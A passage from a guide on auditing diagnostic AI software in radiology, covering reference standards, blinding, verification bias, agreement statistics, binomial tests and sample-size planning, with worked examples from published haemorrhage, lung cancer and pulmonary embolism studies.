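| Radiologists' reports | Cancer diagnosis | 66.3% | 98.0% | 35.7% |

The last row shows why the original report ranks low as a reference standard. The reports recorded no suspicion of cancer for 31 of the 92 patients who had it. If the software marked one of those cancers, the mark counted as a false positive under the first standard. The software's two sensitivities are still fairly close, with overlapping confidence intervals (44% to 64% and 50% to 71%).

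Some of the cancers may have been impossible to find. A chest radiologist who looked again at the X-rays of the 92 patients could see the cancer on only 75. For those, the software's sensitivity was 68.0% and the reports' sensitivity was 80.0%. The results for all 92 patients show how many cancers this way of using X-rays would miss. The results for the 75 are a fairer test of the software, but they depend on the judgement of one radiologist who knew that every patient had cancer. A team should decide before the audit which result it will compare with its standard.

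The cancer diagnoses were not perfect either. Maiter and colleagues searched the team's records for lung cancer diagnoses made up to six months after the last X-ray, and counted everyone without one as free of lung cancer. Clinicians saw the radiologists' reports but not the software's output, so a suspicious report could lead to a CT and a diagnosis, while a mark from the software could not. A cancer that only the software had marked might therefore have stayed undiagnosed and been counted as a false positive. This could have made the software look somewhat worse, but it cannot explain most of the 943 false positives, because in about 70% of them the software had marked normal anatomy, such as the end of a rib.

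### When the senior radiologist's report is the truth

*Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage* (Pedrini, Chrysostomou and colleagues, 2026) compared software from the company Aidoc with residents (radiologists in training) on 2,153 emergency head CT scans in Geneva. A resident wrote a preliminary report on each scan, and an attending radiologist (a fully qualified senior) then checked it and issued the final report. The study treated the final report as correct and used it as the only reference standard. By that standard, 331 scans showed a brain haemorrhage.

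| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Haemorrhages missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 84.0% | 94.4% | 53 |
| Residents | 96.4% | 99.6% | 12 |

This comparison favours the residents because the attending started from their reports. If a resident missed a small haemorrhage and the attending missed it too, the study counted the resident as correct. The software had no such advantage because the attending never saw its output. Strictly speaking, both sensitivities are positive percent agreement.

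This is unlikely to account for the whole difference. The software flagged 101 scans that the attending had called clear. For the software to match the residents' sensitivity, at least 41 of those flags would have to be real haemorrhages that both the resident and the attending had missed. A senior radiologist looked at the images the software had labelled, and the paper gives harmless explanations for the flags, such as thickened membranes, calcium deposits and image artefacts. The residents probably did outperform the software, but the true sensitivities may be lower than 96.4% for the residents and 84.0% for the software, because nobody re-read the scans that the software, the resident and the attending had all called clear.

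### Blinding

Blinding means that the people deciding what a scan showed do not know what the software found. A radiologist who can see the software's mark may look harder at that spot and be more inclined to agree with it, and may search less carefully when the software has found nothing. Both effects make the software look more accurate. An audit by the reporting company Medica had this weakness because its single auditor was not blinded.

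Ambrogio and colleagues did this part well by having two consultant radiologists review each scan independently and blind, with a third settling disagreements. To blind its reviewers, a team can remove the software's marks, mix positive and negative scans in random order and withhold the original reports. It should also avoid telling reviewers how many scans were positive, because those who expect a lot of disease may read faint findings differently. The software had flagged nearly half of the scans in the London review, compared with about 2% in ordinary work.

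If the original report is the reference standard, the radiologist who wrote it must also have worked without the software. Sheffield and Geneva both ensured this by using shadow mode, in which the software runs on live scans but clinicians don't see its output. Both hospitals sent the results to a separate research archive. Once a department's radiologists start using the software, their reports partly reflect its findings. The FDA warns that a benchmark incorporating the new test tends to overstate agreement with it. An audit of software already in use therefore needs a new, blinded reading of the scans.

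### Partial verification in the London lung clot evaluation

Even a careful, blinded panel can produce a misleading result if it reviews the wrong mix of scans. This can happen through partial verification, where the truth is established for only some scans, usually the ones the software flagged. The resulting bias is a long-standing problem. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 112 studies in major medical journals that found this kind of bias in 54% of them.

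Guy's and St Thomas' NHS Foundation Trust was considering buying Aidoc software for detecting incidental pulmonary embolism, which is a blood clot in the lung arteries found on a CT scan done for another reason. Ambrogio and colleagues ran it on scans of 5,042 patients from January to September 2022. The software flagged 93 scans as positive. The radiologists had time to review only 200 scans, so they took all 93 positives and 107 randomly chosen negatives. They later excluded one negative scan because it showed only the base of the lungs.

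| | Clot | No clot | Not reviewed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software positive | 81 | 12 | 0 | 93 |
| Software negative | 3 | 103 | 4,842 | 4,948 |

Among the reviewed scans, the software found 81 of 84 clots, a sensitivity of 96.4%. For the full group, the paper assumed that all 4,842 unreviewed scans were free of clots, so the number of missed clots stayed at three and the sensitivity at 96.4%.

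The assumption is very hard to believe. If there had been only three missed clots among 4,948 negative scans, the chance that a random sample of 106 would include all three is about 1 in 100,000. Because the radiologists chose the negatives at random, the rate of missed clots in the sample is the best estimate of the rate among all the negatives. What follows is a recalculation from the published counts, not a result given in the paper:

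1. The software missed clots on 3 of 106 negative scans, or 2.8%.
2. The same rate among all 4,948 negatives gives about 140 missed clots.
3. Adding the 81 clots the software found gives a total of about 221.
4. The estimated sensitivity is 81 ÷ 221, or 37%.

The estimate is very uncertain because it depends on three scans. The 95% confidence interval for 3 out of 106 runs from about 0.6% to 8%, which would mean 29 to 398 missed clots in the full group. Sensitivity could therefore be from about 17% to 74%. The paper's interval, 89.9% to 99.3%, does not overlap this range.

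The other measures show that neither of the paper's two sets of results is right throughout.

| Measure | Paper, reviewed scans | Paper, all scans | Recalculated, all scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 96.4% | 96.4% | 37% |
| Specificity | 89.7% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 87.1% | 87.1% | 87.1% |
| Negative predictive value | 97.2% | 99.9% | 97.2% |

The sensitivity estimate of 37% may be too low. It implies that 4.4% of patients had a clot, whereas the paper cites earlier studies with rates of 1.3% to 2.6%. If the true rate were 2.6%, there would have been about 131 clots and the sensitivity would be about 62%. But incidental clots are more common in people with cancer, and the trust treats many cancer patients. The paper also cites a study of cancer patients with a rate of 4.0%. In other studies it cites, radiologists failed to report more than half of incidental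 clots, so some published rates may be too low.

The nature of the three misses matters more. Two were atypical findings, a chronic web (a band of scar-like tissue left by an old clot) and a tumour growing into the lung artery. A hospital might reasonably say it did not buy the software to find these. Counting only the third miss gives an estimated sensitivity of 63%, but with a range from about 24% to 99%. A team that excludes such findings would have to apply the same exclusion to the 81 clots the software found, some of which may also have been old. The team should define the exclusion before the review, since misses would be easy to excuse afterwards.

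The evaluation therefore supports the positive predictive value of 87% and shows that false alarms were rare, but it does not establish how many clots the software missed. Ambrogio and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated the number of misses, and note that other studies of the product, including a Dutch one, also reviewed scans in batches. They still conclude that the software had high sensitivity.

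### The correction of Begg and Greenes

The recalculation above is the simplest form of a method that Colin Begg and Robert Greenes proposed in the 1980s. It uses the checked scans to estimate how many unchecked scans show disease:

corrected sensitivity = (P × p) ÷ [(P × p) + (N × n)]

Here P is the number of scans the software classified as positive, and p is the share of checked positives with the disease. N is the number it classified as negative, and n is the share of checked negatives with the disease. For the London evaluation, P × p is 81 and N × n is about 140.

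Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example in which some positives also go unchecked. Of 500 people screened for cancer, 100 have an abnormal scan. Doctors biopsy 75 of them and find cancer in 50. They also biopsy 40 of the 400 people with normal scans and find cancer in five. Among the people biopsied, sensitivity is 50 ÷ 55, or 91%. Applying these cancer rates to everyone screened gives about 67 cancers among people with abnormal scans and 50 among those with normal ones, so the corrected sensitivity is 67 ÷ 117, or 57%.

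The correction can also make a large difference with real patients. Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies*, apply it to a heart scan that 2,688 patients had, and it lowers the scan's sensitivity from 97.5% to 81.9%. Only 471 of the patients went on to angiography, which settled the diagnosis.

The method assumes that, among scans with the same software result, the decision to check one did not depend on whether disease was present. This is often untrue in clinical practice, because doctors are more likely to investigate patients who look ill. Analysts can allow for some of this by applying the correction separately to groups such as older and younger patients, but only for recorded factors. Arifin and Yusof estimated the heart scan's sensitivity at 71.2% when they used another method, which allows the decision to depend on the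 disease itself. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) therefore relays the advice to check a random share of the negatives. The London team did so, which makes the recalculation more reliable than most.

Even with random selection, estimates based on small numbers are imprecise. In the example by Cronin and Vickers, corrected sensitivity is 77% if the biopsies find two cancers among the normal scans, 87% if they find one and 100% if they find none. One patient out of 500 can change the result by ten percentage points or more. If the London radiologists had found two misses instead of three, the estimate would have been 46% instead of 37%.

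The remedy is to review more negatives. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) gives the statistics for the same design, in which all the positives and a random sample of the negatives are reviewed. The method was developed for programs that search health records, but the arithmetic is the same for scans. With the London counts, the formula gives a range of about 16% to 64% for sensitivity, similar to the one above.

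Their method also lets a team plan its sample in advance. If the London team had expected about 50 missed clots among its negatives, it would have needed to review roughly 1,500 negative scans to estimate sensitivity to within about 10 percentage points either way, or about 800 for 15 points. Few departments can spare that much time, but a team that knows the required sample size beforehand can choose to audit only the positive predictive value and report that it did so.

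A team can reduce the work by sampling some negatives more heavily than others. If the software gives each scan a score, misses may be concentrated just below the threshold, so the team can review more of those scans and fewer of the low-scoring ones. It must then scale up the results from each group separately. In simulations by Tang and colleagues, this approach improved precision when misses were concentrated in certain score groups, but helped little when the score predicted them poorly.

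### Reviewing only the disagreements

Auditors can also save time by comparing the software's results with the original reports and reviewing only the scans on which they disagree. This finds individual mistakes efficiently, and a department may want to do it for patient safety. But it cannot measure sensitivity, because it never finds disease that both the software and the radiologist missed.

Suppose 100 scans show a disease. The software finds 80 of them, the radiologist finds 5 of the other 20, and both miss the remaining 15. If the team reviews only the scans on which the two disagree, it will count 85 diseased scans. The software's sensitivity will then appear to be 80 ÷ 85, or 94%, when it is really 80%. The radiologist's sensitivity will also look too high, because the same 15 scans are missing from that calculation.

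The same thing happens with false alarms. If the software and the radiologist both mistake a blood vessel for a nodule, nobody reviews the scan and the team counts the software's finding as a true positive.

*Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, reports that experts generally advise against resolving only the disagreements because it gives biased estimates. The FDA says it knows of no valid way to estimate sensitivity and specificity with this approach, even with a perfect reference standard. It accepts a design that reviews all the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements, as long as the team scales up the sample's results to represent all the agreements.

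In the example, suppose the software and the radiologist agree that 800 scans are clear, including the 15 with missed disease. The team reviews a random 200 of those 800 and finds four diseased scans. Because it reviewed a quarter of the 800, it estimates that they include 16 diseased scans in total. The estimated sensitivity is 80 ÷ (85 + 16), or 79%, close to the true 80%. Another random 200 might contain one missed case or seven, so the team should calculate a confidence interval for this estimate as well.

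## Testing whether the software meets the standard

Once a team knows what each scan showed, it can count how often the software was right and compare the result with the standard. Finding 86% of haemorrhages in one sample does not prove that the software meets a standard of 85%, because another sample might have given 81% or 90%. An audit by Medica, a British company whose radiologists report scans remotely for hospitals, is a good worked example because anyone can redo its calculations from the published counts. In *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software*, Pettet, West and colleagues (2024) tested version 2.0 of a product that detects brain haemorrhages, using scans from September 2023 to January 2024. Their figures illustrate the method but do not show how the product performs now.

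### The Medica audit

Medica has used Qure.ai's qER software since the end of 2020. When qER finds a possible haemorrhage on a head CT scan, it flags the scan in the radiologist's worklist and outlines the suspected bleed on a separate image. For the audit, Medica randomly selected 1,416 scans from a pool of 27,432 eligible scans from 44 UK hospitals over four months. Removing 101 duplicates left 1,315 scans, one per patient. The pool contained only scans that qER had analysed successfully, so the results exclude scans it rejected.

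Thirty radiologists, five of them neuroradiologists, audited the scans. For each scan, the auditor looked at the images first, then at the original report and the software's output, and then recorded whether the software was right. No auditor checked their own earlier report. However, the auditors were not blinded, only one judged each scan, and four of the paper's seven authors worked for Qure.ai. The auditors read every sampled scan, whether or not the software had flagged it, so the audit avoids partial verification.

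| | Auditor: haemorrhage | Auditor: no haemorrhage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software positive | 96 | 69 | 165 |
| Software negative | 16 | 1,134 | 1,150 |
| Total | 112 | 1,203 | 1,315 |

The software flagged 96 of the 112 scans on which the auditors saw a haemorrhage, a positive percent agreement of 85.7% with a confidence interval from 77.8% to 91.6%. It agreed with the auditors on 94.3% of the scans they called clear (92.8% to 95.5%). The second interval is much narrower because the sample had more than ten times as many clear scans as scans with a haemorrhage.

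Of the 16 haemorrhages the software missed, nine were subarachnoid (in the fluid-filled space around the brain), four were subdural (under the brain's tough outer covering) and three were in the brain tissue itself. The auditors described eight of the nine subarachnoid bleeds as small or tiny, and reported none of the 16 as significant. They attributed 21 of the 69 false alarms to patient movement, 15 to tumours, 14 to calcium deposits and 10 to veins that looked unusually bright. The other nine had rarer or unknown causes.

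This failure analysis is useful in daily work because a radiologist who knows that movement causes false alarms can treat a flag on a blurred scan with more caution. The manufacturer also warns about this problem. But a list of errors doesn't show how often the software fails on blurred scans. To calculate that rate, a team must also count the blurred scans that the software read correctly.

Pettet and colleagues conclude that the software showed very good agreement with radiologists, but they did not set a pass mark beforehand. They planned the sample size using 85% as the lowest agreement they expected, but did not test the result against that figure. The project is therefore closer to a service evaluation than to a clinical audit. Another team could use the same design for an audit by setting a standard before it starts.

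### Agreement with one auditor

The paper reports agreement instead of sensitivity because the auditors' opinion was the only benchmark, and that opinion could be wrong. Suppose the software and the auditors had both missed five more small bleeds. The software would then have found 96 of 117 haemorrhages, or 82%, but the published table would be the same. Auditor error could also make the software look less accurate than it is, because a real haemorrhage that the software flagged and an auditor dismissed would count as a false alarm.

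The auditors looked at the images first, which partly made up for the lack of blinding, but they did not have to record a finding before seeing the software's output. A team can easily fix this by having the system hide the output until the auditor enters a finding.

Agreement also depends on whose positive scans are used as the denominator. The software flagged 85.7% of the scans that the auditors called positive, but the auditors confirmed only 96 of the 165 scans that the software flagged (58.2%). Pettet and colleagues call the second figure a positive predictive value, but the FDA guidance they followed for their other terms states that predictive values cannot be calculated without a reference standard, because the patients' true condition is unknown. The figure is still useful as a measure of workload, since a second radiologist saw no haemorrhage in about four in ten flagged scans.

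The overall agreement of 93.5% is the least informative result. It has the same weakness as overall accuracy, because software that never flagged anything would have scored 91.5%. The FDA discourages using overall agreement by itself.

### Why kappa was 0.66 and AC1 was 0.92

Two readers will agree on some scans by luck. Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1 are statistics that try to remove this lucky agreement, and both use the same formula:

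(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

For both kappa and AC1, a value of 1 means perfect agreement. On the Medica data, kappa was 0.66 and AC1 was 0.92. The values differ because the two statistics define chance agreement differently.

Kappa's correction for chance treats each reader as making positive calls at random, at their own usual rate. The software called 12.5% of scans positive and the auditors 8.5%. At those rates, both would report "haemorrhage" on 1.1% of scans and "clear" on 80%, so the agreement expected by chance is 81.1%. For AC1, chance agreement is twice the average rate of positive calls (10.5%) multiplied by the average rate of negative calls (89.5%), which is only 18.8%.

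| | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 93.5% | 93.5% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 81.1% | 18.8% |
| Result | 0.66 | 0.92 |

Kappa and AC1 are equal when positive and negative scans are equally common. If the software and the auditors had the same positive and negative percent agreement in a sample where half the scans showed haemorrhage, both statistics would be 0.80. As haemorrhage becomes rarer, kappa falls and AC1 rises, even though the software is no better or worse at recognising either kind of scan.

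Statisticians disagree about whether to prefer kappa or AC1. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017) recommends AC1 in all cases because kappa can be very low even when readers agree most of the time. In its example, three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials by whether researchers had randomised individuals or communities. Observed agreement was 84%, but kappa was 0.04 and AC1 was 0.88. The low kappa is more reasonable than it looks, though, because one evaluator put all 57 trials in the same category, and that person's answers therefore did not help tell the two kinds apart.

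AC1 has the opposite weakness, which matters more in an audit. On the Medica sample, software that never flagged a scan would have a kappa of 0 but an AC1 of 0.91. The real software found 96 haemorrhages and had an AC1 of 0.92, so an audit team that relied on AC1 could hardly tell the two apart.

Pettet and colleagues describe their AC1 as "almost perfect" agreement. The phrase comes from a scale that the statisticians Landis and Koch proposed for kappa, on which 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged the cut-offs were arbitrary. In *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) advise against applying the scale to AC1. They also warn against comparing kappa values between studies, because kappa depends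 heavily on how common the disease is.

Neither kappa nor AC1 can show whether software meets a standard for sensitivity, because both combine missed haemorrhages and false alarms into one number. A team can report either statistic if readers expect it, but should base its decision on the two-by-two table.

### The exact binomial test

The exact binomial test compares a count with a fixed standard. It calculates how often a sample would give a result at least as good, or at least as bad, as the one observed if the software's true detection rate equalled the standard. The test assumes that the software has the same chance of finding each haemorrhage and that one result does not affect another, so Medica was right to keep only one scan per patient.

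If the true rate is p, the chance of finding exactly k haemorrhages out of n is:

C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k scans from n. A team that had set a standard of 80% would put p = 0.80 and n = 112 into the formula, work out the chance for every k from 96 to 112, and add these up to get 7.8%. Software that found exactly 80% of haemorrhages in the long run would therefore do at least this well in about one audit in 13.

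The table gives the same calculation for five possible standards, none of which is Medica's. The results are recalculations from the published counts. The test treats a chance below 2.5% in either direction as strong enough evidence, to match a two-sided 95% interval. For simplicity, the table takes the auditors' findings as correct.

| Standard | Chance of finding 96 or more if the true rate equals the standard | Chance of finding 96 or fewer | Verdict on 96 of 112 | Number the software must find to show it exceeds the standard |
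|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.4% | 99.8% | Above the standard | 94 |
| 80% | 7.8% | 95% | Undecided | 99 |
| 85% | 48% | 62% | Undecided | 103 |
| 90% | 95% | 9.2% | Undecided | 108 |
| 95% | Over 99.9% | 0.01% | Below the standard | 111 |

The audit rules out a true detection rate as low as 75% or as high as 95%, but its result is consistent with both 80% and 90%. The software would miss one haemorrhage in five at 80% and one in ten at 90%.

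A team that wanted its software to pass could treat a lack of evidence as a finding. With a standard of 90%, it could truthfully report that the result was "not significantly below the standard" (the chance of 96 or fewer is 9.2%) and then conclude that the software had met it. A sceptic with a standard of 80% could make the same error by reporting that the result was "not significantly above the standard" and concluding that the software had failed.

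Accepting any result that is not significantly below the standard is a mistake, partly because it makes small audits easier to pass. With a standard of 90% and 112 brain haemorrhages, the software could pass after finding only 94 (84%). With ten haemorrhages, it could miss three and still pass, because the sample would be too small to show that it fell below the standard.

### The lower limit must clear the standard

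The software should pass only if the lower confidence limit is above the standard. *Targeted test evaluation* (Korevaar, Gopalakrishna and colleagues, 2019) defines the standard as the lowest sensitivity and specificity that would justify using the test for its intended purpose, and requires the lower limits for both to exceed it. *A Seamless Design* (Bibiza‐Freiwald, Vach and Zapf, 2025) states the same rule formally and recommends basing the decision on confidence intervals because they give more information than a p-value alone.

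By this rule, an audit can end in three ways:

- The whole interval is above the standard, and the software meets it.
- The whole interval is below the standard, and the software fails.
- The interval includes the standard, and the audit has not settled the question.

Medica's interval for positive percent agreement starts at 77.8%, so the software would have passed a standard of 75% but not one of 80%. For clear scans, the interval starts at 92.8%, enough to pass a standard of 90%. A team that required 80% on the first measure and 90% on the second would have to call the overall result undecided.

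Korevaar and colleagues describe a study in which this rule changed the conclusion. The investigators tested six checklists for diagnosing streptococcal infection in children with a sore throat. They had required a sensitivity and specificity above 85%. One checklist exceeded 85% on both measures, but its confidence intervals extended below 85%, so the investigators concluded that none of the six was accurate enough.

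Some manufacturers use the rule too. According to its clearance (FDA, 2025), the manufacturer of Scaida BrainCT-ICH, another brain haemorrhage product, required both lower limits to exceed 80%. The product passed, with a sensitivity of 86.7% and an interval from 81.1% to 90.8%. Medica's result was only one percentage point lower, but its interval started below 80%, mainly because its sample contained 112 haemorrhages, compared with about 188 in the manufacturer's.

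Under this rule, software whose true sensitivity exactly equals the standard will pass no more than 2.5% of audits, however many scans the team reads. This strictness is reasonable if the standard is the lowest level that is safe for patients, since a team should have good evidence before it relies on software that may only just meet it. But the rule as it stands is unsuitable for checking a manufacturer's claim. If a company claims a sensitivity of 87% and the product achieves exactly that, the lower confidence limit will almost always be below the claim.

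A team can deal with this by setting the minimum somewhat below the claim, for example at 80%, and requiring the lower limit to be above that minimum. Or it can check only for evidence that the product falls short of the claim, which would be an upper limit below 87%. The second check may be enough to support a complaint to the supplier, but passing it does not show that the product is good enough for patients.

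The team should also record, before seeing the results, which method it will use to calculate the confidence interval. Medica used the exact (Clopper–Pearson) method, which gives 77.8% to 91.6%. Wilson's method gives 78.0% to 91.0% on the same data. Korevaar and colleagues use a one-sided interval, which puts the whole 5% risk of error at the lower end and would raise Medica's lower limit to about 79%. These differences are small, but they could decide a close result, so a team that waited until it had the results could pick a method that lets the software pass.

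### How many scans to audit

Medica's team planned its sample in advance, which is uncommon. Korevaar and colleagues cite a review of 126 published accuracy studies in which no more than 11% justified their sample size. The usual formula for estimating sensitivity to within a chosen margin is:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Here n is the number of scans with the disease, p is the expected sensitivity, and d is the margin on either side. Pettet and colleagues expected at least 85% and wanted a margin of 6.25 to 7 percentage points:

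- For a margin of 7 points, 3.84 × 0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 0.07² = 100.
- For a margin of 6.25 points, 3.84 × 0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 0.0625² = 125.

This matches the auditors' stated aim of 100 to 125 haemorrhages. Dividing the number of positive scans needed by the share of scans expected to show the disease gives the total number of scans needed. At the 8% they expected, 1,400 scans would contain about 112 haemorrhages, which happens to be the number they found.

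The formula is approximate and can underestimate the number of scans needed when sensitivity is high. For a sensitivity of 90% and a margin of 5 points, it gives 139 diseased cases. Bujang (2023), in *An Elaboration on Sample Size Planning*, used exact intervals instead and got a total of 395 patients when 40% have the disease, which means 158 diseased cases.

More importantly, this formula only sets the width of the interval. If the result were 85%, as the team expected, Medica's plan would give a lower limit of about 78%. The plan could therefore have shown that the software reached 85% only if the software did much better than expected.

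To show that software exceeds a standard, a team needs a different formula. It has to name the standard (p₀) and the sensitivity it believes the software really has (p₁):

n = [1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of passing software that only just equals the standard to 2.5%. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of passing software that is as good as the team believes, a probability known as the power of the test. For a standard of 85% and a true sensitivity of 90%, the calculation is:

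1. 1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15) = 0.700
2. 0.84 × √(0.90 × 0.10) = 0.252
3. (0.700 + 0.252)² ÷ 0.05² = about 360

The audit would need about 360 haemorrhages, more than three times as many as Medica had. At 8% prevalence, finding that many would take about 4,500 scans. Medica's 30 auditors, who read about 44 scans each, would have had to read 150 each.

The number depends mostly on the gap between the standard and the truth, because the formula divides by the square of that gap.

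| Standard | True sensitivity | Haemorrhages needed | Scans needed at 8% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | About 110 | About 1,400 |
| 85% | 95% | About 80 | About 1,000 |
| 85% | 92% | About 180 | About 2,200 |
| 85% | 90% | About 360 | About 4,500 |
| 85% | 88% | About 1,050 | About 13,000 |

The first row shows that Medica's sample was about the right size to test the software against a standard of 80%, if the software really found 90% of haemorrhages. The last row shows that an audit is a poor way to prove that software is slightly better than the standard.

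Published plans use the same method with different risks of error. *A multi-centre prospective evaluation of THEIA*, a New Zealand study of software that looks for diabetic eye disease, set a minimum sensitivity of 75% and expected 85%. It required at least 149 patients with disease among 840 participants. Korevaar and colleagues calculate that the sore throat study would have needed 179 infected children to show a sensitivity of at least 85% if the true value was 92%. They allow a 5% risk of a false pass and require 90% power. The formula gives both figures once the 1.96 and 0.84 are replaced with the values for those risks. The German Cancer Research Center (DKFZ) has an online calculator for testing sensitivity and specificity against minimum values.

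If the software must pass on both sensitivity and specificity, the team should plan for more than 80% power on each. With 80% on each, the chance of passing both would be only about 64%. In an ordinary sample, the difficulty is mainly in getting enough power for sensitivity, because scans that show disease are scarcer than clear ones.

An audit needs many more scans when a disease is rare. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) gives a typical cancer rate of 0.5% in European screening programmes, so finding 360 cancers would take 72,000 mammograms. Few hospitals could audit that many. Several hospitals can combine their results if they use the same version of the software at the same threshold, or one hospital can cover a longer period.

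A team can also save work by stopping early when the software is clearly failing. Bibiza-Freiwald and colleagues describe a design with one early check, at which investigators may abandon the study but not declare success. Because the software cannot pass at this check, the final test needs no correction for the extra look at the data. A team that instead tests after every batch of scans and stops as soon as the software passes will approve too many poor products, because each extra test is another chance to pass by luck.

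### Small samples and samples with no misses

Most hospital audits will be smaller than Medica's. The Royal College of Radiologists' nodule template suggests 50 examinations, but 50 head scans like Medica's would contain only about four haemorrhages. Even 30 haemorrhages allow only a rough estimate of sensitivity. If the software finds 27 of them, its measured sensitivity is 90%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 73% to 98%, so it could be missing anywhere from one haemorrhage in 50 to more than one in four.

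With 30 haemorrhages and a standard of 85%, the software would have to find all 30 to pass, since the lower confidence limit for 29 is 83%. A product with a true sensitivity of 90% would find all 30 in only about 4% of audits. The team can calculate this before anyone reads a scan. If the team cannot find more cases, it should plan to report an estimate and look for patterns in the errors, rather than run a test that a good product will almost certainly fail.

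An audit that finds no misses can be especially misleading, because a sensitivity of 100% looks conclusive. By the rule of three, software that misses none of n diseased scans could still have a true miss rate as high as about 3 ÷ n. If it misses none of 30 haemorrhages, its true miss rate could be as high as about 10%.

The rule follows from the binomial formula. If the software misses a share m of haemorrhages, the chance of finding n in a row is (1 − m)ⁿ. The highest miss rate reasonably compatible with a perfect result is the one at which this chance falls to 5%. For small m, that happens when m × n is about 3, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −3.0.

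| Diseased scans, none missed | Highest compatible miss rate | Sensitivity is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | About 26% | 74% |
| 30 | About 10% | 90% |
| 60 | About 5% | 95% |
| 300 | About 1% | 99% |

The first row uses the exact calculation because the rule would give 30%, which is too pessimistic for such a small sample. All four rows use a one-sided 95% limit. For the lower end of a two-sided 95% interval, a team would use 3.7 instead of 3, which lowers the guaranteed sensitivity for 30 scans from 90% to about 88%.

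The choice between the approximate and exact methods can determine whether a study is large enough. *Minimally acceptable criteria and required sample size* plans a study of a prenatal blood test for sickle cell disease that must have a sensitivity of at least 99%. Using the approximate formula, the paper calculates that 268 affected pregnancies will be enough if the test never misses a case. By the exact method, 268 cases without a miss give a lower confidence limit of 98.9%, just below the standard, and the study would need 299. If the true sensitivity is 99.5% instead of 100%, the paper's estimate rises to 2,582 affected pregnancies among more than 65,000 pregnancies in total.

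The rule of three also applies to false alarms. If the software flags none of 100 healthy scans, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3%. In a hospital that takes 20,000 head scans a year, that could mean several hundred false alarms annually.

### Subgroups

Software that meets the standard overall may still do badly for some patients, scanners or hospitals. The FDA recommends reporting results separately for each site and for relevant groups of patients. When comparing these results, auditors may miss a real difference or mistake chance variation for one.

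Pettet and colleagues found no association between incorrect results and age or sex, but their analysis could have missed a very large difference between the sexes. For sex, they report an odds ratio of 1.56, with a confidence interval from 0.36 to 7.03. The odds ratio is one sex's odds of an error (errors divided by correct results) divided by the other's, so 1 means no difference. The data are therefore compatible with one sex having anywhere from about a third of the other's odds of an error to seven times those odds.

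The odds ratio of 1.56 for sex is hard to interpret because the statistical model also allowed the effect of sex to change with age. In such a model, the odds ratio for sex applies to patients whose age is zero, unless the analysts shift the age scale first. If they entered age in ordinary years, 1.56 is the odds ratio for newborns, although every patient in the audit was an adult. This would also help to explain why the interval is so wide. The direction of the difference is uncertain too, because the paper's table appears to treat men as the comparison group but its footnote names women.

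The model also combined missed haemorrhages with false alarms. If the software missed more haemorrhages in women but gave them fewer false alarms, the differences could cancel out. A simpler analysis would compare detection rates in the 55 women and 57 men who had a haemorrhage, but even this comparison would be weak. If, hypothetically, 5 of the 16 misses were in women and 11 in men, the software would have found 91% of haemorrhages in women and 81% in men, and this gap of ten percentage points would not be statistically significant.

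Results for individual hospitals would be even less reliable. Nineteen of the 44 hospitals together supplied about 10% of the scans, or roughly seven each. At the audit's overall rate, most of these 19 would have had one haemorrhage or none, so Medica could not have learned from this sample whether the software worked well at any of them.

Running many tests creates the opposite problem. With the usual threshold of 0.05, a test has a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists. If a team runs 20 independent tests and there are no real differences, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If it compared each of Medica's 44 hospitals with the rest, it should expect about two to stand out by chance, even if none really differed. A team that then investigated those two hospitals would probably come up with a mistaken but plausible explanation, such as an old scanner.

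The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 20 tests, a p-value would have to be below 0.0025. This keeps the overall risk of a false finding at or below 5%, but it also makes real differences harder to detect, and an audit with 16 misses already has little chance of detecting them.

A better approach is to run fewer tests, on two or three groups that the team names before the audit because it has reason to expect trouble there. For haemorrhage software, these could include scans blurred by movement, based on the failure analysis, and patients with previous brain surgery or metal implants, whom the manufacturer warns about. If a group is important enough to have its own pass mark, it also needs its own sample size. Showing that the software's sensitivity on blurred scans exceeds 85% would take about 360 blurred scans with a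 haemorrhage, if the true figure is 90%.

For all other groups, the team can report the counts and confidence intervals without testing against the standard. It should not conclude that the software works in one group and fails in another just because only one of them meets the standard. If the software finds 90% of haemorrhages at two hospitals, 270 of 300 at a large one and 27 of 30 at a small one, the lower confidence limits are 86% and 73%, so only the large hospital meets a standard of 80%.

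A surprising difference is worth testing on new scans, because the scans where it was first noticed will always appear to confirm it. If Medica suspected that the software was weak on small subarachnoid haemorrhages, because they made up at least half of the misses, it could collect new cases from its later work and measure the detection rate on those alone.

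## Comparing readings with and without AI on the same scans

A team that has tested software against a standard may also want to know whether radiologists report more accurately with the software than without it. The best evidence compares results with and without the software on the same scans, because only the reading differs. However, the "with AI" result is often calculated rather than taken from a radiologist who used the software.

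### Three comparisons that look alike

| Comparison | What the team compares | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Standalone | The software's output and the original report | Which of the two made fewer errors |
| Added flags | The original report, and the same report plus every correct flag the software raised | The most that the software could have added |
| Assisted reading | The same radiologists' readings without and with the software's output | Whether radiologists report better or worse with the software |

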